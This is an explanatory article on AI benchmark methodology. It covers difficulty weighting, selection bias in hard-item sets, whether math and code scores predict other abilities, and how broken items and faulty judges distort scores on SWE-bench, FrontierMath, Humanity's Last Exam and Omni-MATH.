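W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Moving an item a distance d changes the gap at that item by at most L × d, so moving all the items to match the target changes the average gap by at most L × W. If the gap under the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models in the same order as the target.

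The limit can be checked on models A and B. If easy items are at 0, medium items at 0.5 and hard items at 1, with target weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, reaching the target from the original battery means moving 40% of the weight across the whole scale, so W = 0.4. B's lead goes from −4 points on medium items to 30 on hard ones, a change of 34 points, or 0.34, over half the scale, so L = 0.68. The distortion is therefore at most 0.4 × 0.68 ≈ 0.27, or 27 points. B's overall lead actually rose by 12.4 points, from 1.2 to 13.6. The limit holds but is loose, and an evaluator rarely knows L before testing the models.

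A designer with no reason to favor any level of difficulty should spread the weight evenly, according to a second result from Sun and colleagues. If one model leads another by 20 points on half of the difficulty scale and ties on the other half, an even spread shows the true average lead of 10 points, whichever half the lead is on. A benchmark with 80% of its weight on the easier half shows 16 points if the lead is on that half, but only 4 if it is on the harder half. Sun and colleagues prove that the even spread is the only target whose worst case equals the true average.

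This neutrality depends on the difficulty scale and on the models used to estimate it. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulties with the one-parameter formula and rescale them so that each benchmark runs from 0 to 1. Evenly spaced values of b do not produce evenly spaced success rates, and one extremely hard item can squeeze all the others toward the easy end. For most benchmarks, the estimates come from 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters. Items spread evenly over a range this wide will include many that the best models always solve, which are useful for comparing all 12 models but not for comparing the top two.

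Sun and colleagues measured how far the items in 25 popular benchmarks were from an even spread across the scale. In ten benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the scale to be evenly spread. Eight benchmarks had a coverage gap, a stretch with no items, that spanned at least 10% of the scale. The table shows five of the 25 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
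|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

An uneven spread and a large gap are separate problems. Of the 25 benchmarks, ScienceQA is the furthest from an even spread but has no large gap, while CORE-Bench Hard is the closest to an even spread and has one.

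Some of the gaps arise because the benchmark has few items. If 30 item difficulties were drawn uniformly at random, the largest gap would average about 0.13, not far below the 0.179 for AIME 2024. HumanEval's gap is harder to explain this way, since with 164 random items the largest gap would average only about 0.03. Sun and colleagues reply that a gap limits what a benchmark can detect, whatever its cause.

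They prove that if a model improves only within a gap in difficulty between items, the benchmark may miss the improvement completely, however many times the evaluator runs it. This matters most to developers who use a benchmark to monitor training. But this is a worst case. Under the one-parameter formula, a more able model does better at every difficulty, so the items on either side of the gap would register some of the improvement.

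To fill gaps, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, which asks a language model to rewrite existing items at a chosen difficulty:

1. Find the largest gap and aim for its midpoint.
2. Take the items closest to that point and have the language model write variants of them.
3. Have a second model check each variant's answer, then give the variant to models of known ability and estimate its difficulty from their results.
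4. Use the closest variants as the starting point for another round, up to eight times.
5. Have a human expert review the best variant before adding it.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, compared with the 35% that perfectly placed items would have achieved. Sun and colleagues also expanded AIME 2024 from 30 items to 50. Adding items avoids the noise that comes from putting more weight on a few existing ones.

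### Matching the mix of real use

Designers who don't know what the score will be used for can default to an even spread. A company choosing a model to answer customer questions can instead weight the items to match the mix of questions it receives. If 90% of those questions are easy, 9% medium and 1% hard, model A would answer 91.9% correctly and model B 90.9%. A is then the better choice, although B led under both earlier sets of weights.

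A test that copies this mix would need about 5,900 items for A's lead to equal two standard errors. Easy items take little work to write, so a test that large may be practical, but a set of 100 would be almost useless for this decision.

Matching a benchmark's mix of items to real use has two weaknesses. Usage records show how often people make a request but not how much depends on the answer, and a rare hard request may matter more than a hundred easy ones. People also stop asking for tasks they have learned today's models can't do, so the hardest work may be missing from the records.

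Evaluators can publish the score and the number of items at each level of difficulty. A company can then weight the levels to suit its own needs, and a researcher interested in the hardest items can see whether their score is based on ten items or ninety.

### Choosing the hardest items from a pool

A common way to get hard items is to write more than the test needs, try them on existing models and keep the ones that most models fail. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) did this for actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. Language models wrote and checked 200 multiple-choice questions. Schmidt then tested 50 models on them and kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy.

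The resulting test was still too easy for the best models. Four of them scored 98%, including GPT-5 mini, which cost about nine cents to run. Average accuracy on the retained questions ranged from 7.8% to 94.1%, so the "hardest" half included some that nearly every model solved. The pool didn't contain 100 questions that were hard for the best models. Averaging over 50 models also favors questions that weak models miss, even if strong models answer them correctly.

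Changing the format seems to have helped more. Schmidt also wrote 100 calculation questions without answer options, and the best score was 87%. The two sets contain different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Schmidt warns that small gaps in the middle of either ranking are not statistically decisive, because a score near 90% on 100 items is uncertain by about six points.

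Choosing items because models failed them also makes the items look harder than they are. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 items, it will fail about 100 of them in a single run. It scores 0% on those 100 in that run but would score about 50% in the next, because it failed them by chance. Pooling results from many models before selecting items reduces this effect. Running the models again after selection removes most of the remaining exaggeration, but a set chosen for failures will also collect broken items.

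The choice of models used to select items can also bias the comparison. If two models are equally able but tend to fail different items, keeping only the items that the first one failed will make the second look far better. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this practice in language-understanding tests. It found that filtering against a model generally lowered every model's score, and that stronger filtering models produced harder sets, but it urged caution in using such sets to compare models.

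Filtering can also narrow what a test covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that a filtered test can entirely stop testing skills that the filtering model already has, even if the task requires them. A later model that lacks one of those skills would then not lose points for it.

SimpleQA used only OpenAI's models to select difficult questions, which may have put those models at a slight disadvantage. A designer can reduce this bias by selecting with models from several developers and leaving those models out of the final ranking. A designer can also collect items that are hard for each of several systems in turn and use them alongside an ordinary, unfiltered test.

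## Does success on program-checked items carry over to the rest?

Designers who want to test only mathematics and code are assuming that all of a model's scores depend on one general ability. If they are right, the model that does best in those two areas will usually also do best on forecasts and obscure facts, and the evaluator can skip the items that are slow or awkward to score. If models instead have several abilities that developers can improve separately, the benchmark needs to include those items.

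### One number for many benchmarks

The main evidence for a general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It applies the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version:

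expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A program estimates all three from the table of scores. Models that took more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale, so the index can compare two models that took different tests.

Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at that level should score 50% on either. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI.

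A single capability number per model fits benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues tested this on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These same scores were used to fit the capability numbers, which makes the test easier than predicting new scores. But capability also tracked the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. R² was 0.85 for that comparison, against a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

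Models also tend to rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

These results mostly show that scores on tests with answer keys agree with one another. Epoch AI explains that the index leaves out benchmarks that rank models by head-to-head votes because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number that predicts scores on these tests may not predict whether a model admits ignorance or writes code that a colleague would accept.

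### Why a high correlation can mislead

The models in these comparisons also differ greatly in strength. The time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations for this reason.

Suppose a model's result on each of two benchmarks is its general ability plus a separate strength on that benchmark, and that the separate strengths are unrelated. If general ability has variance V across the models and each separate strength has variance S, the correlation between the benchmarks is

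V / (V + S).

Suppose the separate strengths have a standard deviation of 4 points, so their variance S is 16. Across models of all generations, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives a correlation of 100/116, or 0.86. Among the leading models, that standard deviation might be only 2 points, which gives a correlation of 4/20, or 0.2. The correlation falls because general ability varies much less among these models, while the separate strengths vary as much as before. An evaluator who relied on the 0.86 would expect mathematics scores to identify the better forecaster of two leading models, but the scores would do so only slightly more often than chance.

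Leading models do score this close together. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.3, with uncertainty ranges of about ten points each.

### What a second number adds

To look for other abilities, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* breaks the scores into weighted sums that each account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum resembles the index and accounts for about half of the variation. The second, which is only borderline significant, contrasts vision and advanced mathematics with tasks in which a model operates a computer. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

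Alongside its general index, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope but using only scores from that field. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models have consistently done better on software than their general index predicts. They have done worse on mathematics, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of the prediction. Programs can check both kinds of item, so even a designer who includes only program-checked items shouldn't use software scores in place of mathematics scores.

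The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the index with four abilities instead of one, which predicts left-out scores much better. FrontierMath falls under scientific knowledge, and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, falls under agentic work. However, the data include groups of people, who find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions hard. Many models show the opposite pattern, so part of the improvement probably comes from differences between people and models. Only 6% of the score table was filled, and the fit settled on one set of abilities only after the lab assumed, among other things, that new releases in a model family tend to improve.

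*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, avoids some of these problems by using answers to individual questions. It covers the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. Ai2 fitted a version of item response theory in which each model has several abilities and each question can depend on any of them. The two main abilities it found match general reasoning and safety, even though the fitting used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure.

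The table shows how strongly scores on seven of the benchmarks correlate with each ability. It omits the sign of the safety correlations because the direction of that scale is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly refusal of disguised harmful requests | 0.14 | 0.90 |
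| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

A mathematics score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse a harmful request. It may be a good predictor of performance on BBQ, because BBQ questions require the model to keep track of who did what. Developers nevertheless commonly group BBQ with safety tests. On WMDP, models score higher when they show less knowledge of weapons, so better reasoners score lower.

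BenchMIRT also supports the view that success carries over, since all six reasoning benchmarks, including MATH and a test of following instructions, align with one ability. But the abilities it finds depend on the benchmarks used, and none of these asked for forecasts. This dependence may also explain why earlier studies disagree. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three abilities in language models and another study that found only one.

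Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, against 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. That simpler method ignores how hard each question is, which a version of BenchMIRT with only one ability could correct, so the gain doesn't prove that a second ability is needed. The newest models in Ai2's study date from March 2025.

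### Facts and forecasts

Success on program-checked items most clearly fails to carry over to how models behave when they don't know a fact. Jackson and colleagues compared results on AA-Omniscience with an overall index of ten other tests, including AIME 2025 and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and found that a high index didn't reliably predict factual reliability. Grok 4 was as accurate as GPT-5, but it gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered just 16% of questions correctly but gave wrong answers to only 26% of the rest. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a modest index, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is stronger on general tasks.

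Someone who relies on a model for legal or medical facts needs to know whether it tends to decline to answer, and a score on proofs or patches doesn't measure that. The tendency may not belong in a measure of ability, though, because a developer can train it into a strong or a weak model.

The evidence on forecasting is weaker and mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best models' forecasts improved steadily, which could result from a general ability or from developers working on each skill separately. GPT-4.5 was the best forecaster in the institute's 2025 sample, but its capability on Ho and colleagues' original scale was 2.09, below the reasoning models o1 (2.28) and o3 (2.51). This hints that a better forecaster is not always more capable overall, although one model's rank depends partly on luck and on which other models were included.

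### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Program checks may not predict success even at programming. SWE-bench accepts any patch that passes the hidden tests, but in a real project a maintainer also decides whether to merge the patch into the shared code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

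Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided every model's merge rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, merge scores still averaged 24 points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

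If every model lost the same share of its passing patches, the tests would exaggerate the scores but still rank the models correctly. METR's results suggest that the share differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had almost the same number of passing patches (63, 61 and 60), but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR also found that merge scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only models that had been the best at their release.

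METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems.

Designers can turn some of a maintainer's standards into scoring criteria, as Cognition does in its benchmark FrontierCode. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution that misses an essential requirement scores 0, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. These figures come from Cognition, which competes in this market with its coding agent, Devin.

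Models with similar scores can also change places between versions. On version 1.1, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, SWE-2 scored 23.9% and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models listed, although the top two kept their places. Both versions grade whether code is fit to merge, so a small lead did not carry over even between two tests of the same kind.

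### Paying experts to judge the work

Slide decks, legal memos and other work with no answer key can instead be graded by asking experts which of two results they prefer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, which took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabeled results from models and people. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time.

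The method measures what a customer would care about, but each comparison took more than an hour. With three samples per task and three graders per sample, evaluating one model on the 220 tasks takes 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work.

Expert verdicts are also less repeatable than a program's. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues offer it as a cheaper option but don't consider it a full substitute. They also couldn't hide the source of every result, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The experts' preferences also mix different qualities, since Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy.

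Artificial Analysis runs its own version, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which turns head-to-head comparisons into chess-style ratings. The top three models are rated 1866, 1857 and 1856, each uncertain by about 26 points. A ten-point lead means the judge should prefer the higher-rated model's work only 51.4% of the time. Evaluators would therefore struggle to rank the leading models this way too, but they could use the method on a wider group of models to check whether a cheaper battery of tests predicts the quality of real work.

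### A test among models of similar strength

The question would be settled if evaluators tried to predict non-checkable scores from checkable ones among models that are about equally strong. For factual questions asked without search, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose models within a narrow band, such as five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Split the factual questions at random into two halves.
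3. Measure how well mathematics and code scores predict the models' net scores on the second half.
4. Measure how well net scores on the first half predict the same thing.

Suppose the factual questions are split into two halves. If mathematics and code scores predict scores on the second half about as well as the first half does, the factual questions add little. If they predict much worse, the factual questions measure something else. The first half is needed for comparison because noise lowers every correlation. When half of the variance in each test's scores is noise, two tests of the same ability will correlate at only 0.5. The mathematics and code tests must also be long enough that noise in their scores doesn't explain a weak prediction.

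There are too few models at the very top for this test, so it needs to include weaker ones too. If ten models showed a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. With thirty models, the range would narrow to about 0.2 to 0.7.

Even a strong correlation would not show why it exists. Epoch AI's article on "Claudiness" describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Program-checked items would predict the rest in both worlds, but in the contingent world they would do so only while developers kept working on the rest. If a widely used benchmark contained only mathematics and code, developers would have a reason to stop. To distinguish the two worlds, Epoch AI suggests testing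 models on an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

Much of the data needed to test this for factual questions already exists. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when it launched the current version of AA-Omniscience in October, and it plots net scores against its overall index. To use that comparison as a test, it would first have to remove the AA-Omniscience questions from the index, because they count toward both scores.

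## When every model fails an item, is the item at fault?

Comparisons between models usually count every failure against the model, but sometimes the item is at fault. The answer key may be wrong, the question may leave out something the model needs, or the grader may reject a correct answer. A broken item looks hard in the results because strong models lose credit on it too.

### Why broken items gather in the hard tail

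Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are broken, and no model gets credit for any of them. A model that solves 90% of the 950 sound items fails the other 95, plus the 50 broken ones. As models improve, they fail fewer and fewer sound items but still fail all 50 broken ones.

| Success on sound items | Sound items failed | Broken items failed | Broken share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
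| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If b is the share of items that are broken and s is the model's success rate on sound items, the broken share of its failures is

b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − s)].

The same formula applies to items that every model fails, if 1 − s is the share of sound items that no model solves. When that share is 1%, broken items make up 84% of the items that every model fails. When it is 30%, they make up only 15%. A grade-school word problem that every leading model fails is therefore almost certainly broken, while the failure of every model on a conjecture in FrontierMath Erdős is weak evidence of a fault.

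Giving hard items extra weight makes the problem worse. If an evaluator gave half the total score to the 69 items that the 98% model failed, broken items would account for 36% of the score.

Real benchmarks often contain more than 5% broken items. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 items from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault, one that makes the item unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. Of the nine fields, mathematics (13.2%) and code (14.1%) had the lowest rates, and safety (42.2%) had the highest. This supports the designers who prefer items that a program can check, though even in mathematics and code more than one item in eight had a major fault.

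The 25.7% is a rough estimate. When people reviewed 56 of the major faults, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly with 91%. An earlier version of Claude also missed a third of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had found and fixed independently.

### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct repairs

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench items and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed items.

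OpenAI picked the 138 SWE-bench Verified items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 items were so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

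- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require details of the developer's own solution. One item asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description. A patch that does the job under any other name fails with an import error.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check for work that the description doesn't mention. In one item, the developer had fixed three bugs in a function at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
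- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

The original SWE-bench filter could not have caught either example, because it only required the developer's own fix to pass. To find out whether the tests accept a different correct solution, a second engineer has to write a patch from the description alone.

The audit found 82 flawed items, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% models had reached. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible, partly because it had memorized some of the projects' later code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

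### SWE-Bench Pro: broken items that models pass

The recommendation didn't last. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public items, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a design that relied more on AI. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 items. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

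- AI agents ran the tests and examined the failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers judged each item, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the items are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 items that the filter let through.

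Models must have passed some of the broken items. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 items, but the agents counted only 531 sound ones, so it passed at least 56 broken items. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Tests that are too lenient explain part of this. They were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's items, and the agents for 4.1%. A model can also pass a test that is too strict by guessing the name it requires or remembering it from training.

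### FrontierMath: from 1 error in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath shows how many errors expert review can miss. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release. Epoch AI then ordered second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a full human review, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12 that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. If the early sample was representative, the second reviewers had caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems they checked.

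The errors were no more common among the problems meant to be hardest. They affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the easier tiers (43%). This comparison doesn't rule out a link between difficulty and errors, because even the easier tiers are hard to check. But reviewing only Tier 4 would have missed most of the errors.

*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while rankings stayed similar. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that drew on secondary leaderboards, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one.

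Corrections alone could barely produce a jump that large. The old score of 35% corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems. Removing seven unsolved problems would raise it to 17 of 41, or 41%. If GPT-5.5 also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. Differences between the two runs or their settings probably contributed. Still, the old score was a poor measure of how many of these problems the model could solve.

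### Humanity's Last Exam: repairing the questions

Removing a hard item raises scores even if nothing was wrong with it, so repairing it is more informative. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from many fields. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers weighed all the evidence. This left 668 questions that needed no change.

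Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions that seemed fixable, and a final reviewer chose between the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed or the answer depended on specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

One repaired question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the drafts a model would accept if it did both jobs. The answer key gave a figure below 100% because rounding differs slightly between hardware operations. But the question was about the algorithm, and in theory the model accepts every draft.

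The table shows how the repairs changed the scores. "Repaired questions" includes only those where the question or the answer changed.

| Model | All questions: before | After | Repaired questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
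| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Many repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so the count of 668 doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam had wrong answers. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 points overall. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, the repaired ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

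The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Reviewers used models' answers to help decide which questions to revisit, and experts could consult models' suggestions while repairing those questions. Although experts made every final decision, the new answer keys could therefore favour answers that models tend to give.

### Omni-MATH-2: the model, the key or the judge

A sound question with a correct key can still produce a false failure if the grader makes a mistake. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes of failure using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading, for example because they ask for a proof or an estimate, or depend on an image.

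Sixty-one of the tagged problems had an image in the original contest, but the dataset usually left it out. On 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly responded that it needed more information. The benchmark's own grading model, Omni-Judge, marked 27 of those 28 responses wrong, and GPT-5 mini marked all of them wrong.

Ballon and colleagues then had both judges grade five models on the 4,181 untagged problems. GPT-5 scored almost the same with either judge, 83.5% with Omni-Judge and 84.5% with GPT-5 mini, although the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers. The two scores and the number of disagreements are enough to work out how the verdicts overlapped:

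| | GPT-5 mini accepts | GPT-5 mini rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge accepts | about 3,340 | about 150 |
| Omni-Judge rejects | about 190 | about 500 |

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements. The dataset was at fault in 14, with 11 wrong or incomplete answers and three badly posed questions. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. Omni-Judge recorded roughly 690 failures for GPT-5. GPT-5 mini accepted 190 of those answers, so most of those 190 failures were Omni-Judge's mistakes. The other 500 could be due to errors by GPT-5 or in the answer key. Ballon and colleagues did not recheck the keys systematically, so the split is unknown.

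A better judge can't fix a wrong answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family. GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, followed its instructions to trust the key and rejected the answer. Omni-Judge, another judge, accepted it, but for the wrong reasons.

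### When do errors change the ranking?

Defenders of flawed benchmarks can reply that errors lower every model's score but don't change the ranking. The full results for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam support this argument. Repairs to Humanity's Last Exam raised each model's score by between 7.8 and 11.5 points. No two models switched order, though the repairs separated two that had been tied.

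Whether the order survives depends on how the models do on the broken items. Let g be the share of broken items that a model passes. Its score is then

(1 − b)s + bg.

If two models pass the same share g of the broken items, their order doesn't change, and the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the share of items that are broken. But suppose model A leads model B by one percentage point on the sound items. If 5% of items are broken, B moves ahead when it passes at least 20 percentage points more of the broken items than A. If 30% are broken, as in SWE-Bench Pro, a difference of three points is enough. GPT-5.2's success on "almost impossible" items shows how such a difference can arise, because a model that has seen the original fix has an advantage on the items with unfair tests.

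Rankings are also fragile when models score near a benchmark's maximum, because sound items barely separate them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, et al., 2025) reports an extreme case from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. After reviewers corrected the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

Item errors can distort scores on a small set of items too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, months before the full revision. One problem's grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2. The other problem had a faulty statement, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. Each problem was worth about two points. Only OpenAI's models gained from the fixes, some by four points.

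The judge can have a larger effect than either. Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. On the easiest quarter of the problems, the change raised all five models' scores by between 1.5 and 3.3 points. On the hardest quarter, it raised Gemini's score by 12 points and lowered Kimi's by 3.9. Giving the hardest items more weight would have amplified this error.

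### Auditing hard items before weighting them

Statistics can help find items that may be faulty. If an item is sound, models with higher overall scores should usually do better on it. Suppose someone had entered 462 as the answer to the 444 item, where the right answer is 38. Strong models would fail it, while a weak model that stopped at the first square it found ending in 444 might pass. Truong and colleagues flag items whose results conflict with overall scores in this way. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged items.

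The method assumes that one ability explains the results, so an evaluator should apply it to each kind of item separately. It also can't assess an item that every model fails, because a column of zeros has no correlation with anything. Somebody has to work through such an item, and the audits suggest a procedure:

1. Ask someone other than the writer to answer each item, using only the question and the tools that the model will have. The grader must accept this person's answer if it is correct, even when it differs in form from the reference solution.
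2. Test strong models from several developers. Select every item that most of them fail, along with a random sample of the items they pass, and don't tell reviewers which group an item came from.
3. Have at least two experts assess the question, the key and the grader separately. They should record a verdict before they see any model's answer or an AI auditor's report.
4. Show them the models' answers. If several models give the same "wrong" answer or point out that information is missing, the experts should look again.
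5. Repair, remove or set aside items under rules fixed in advance, without checking which models would gain. Uncertain items get no weight.
6. Rescore every model on the changed items and publish the result as a new version. Only then set the weights.

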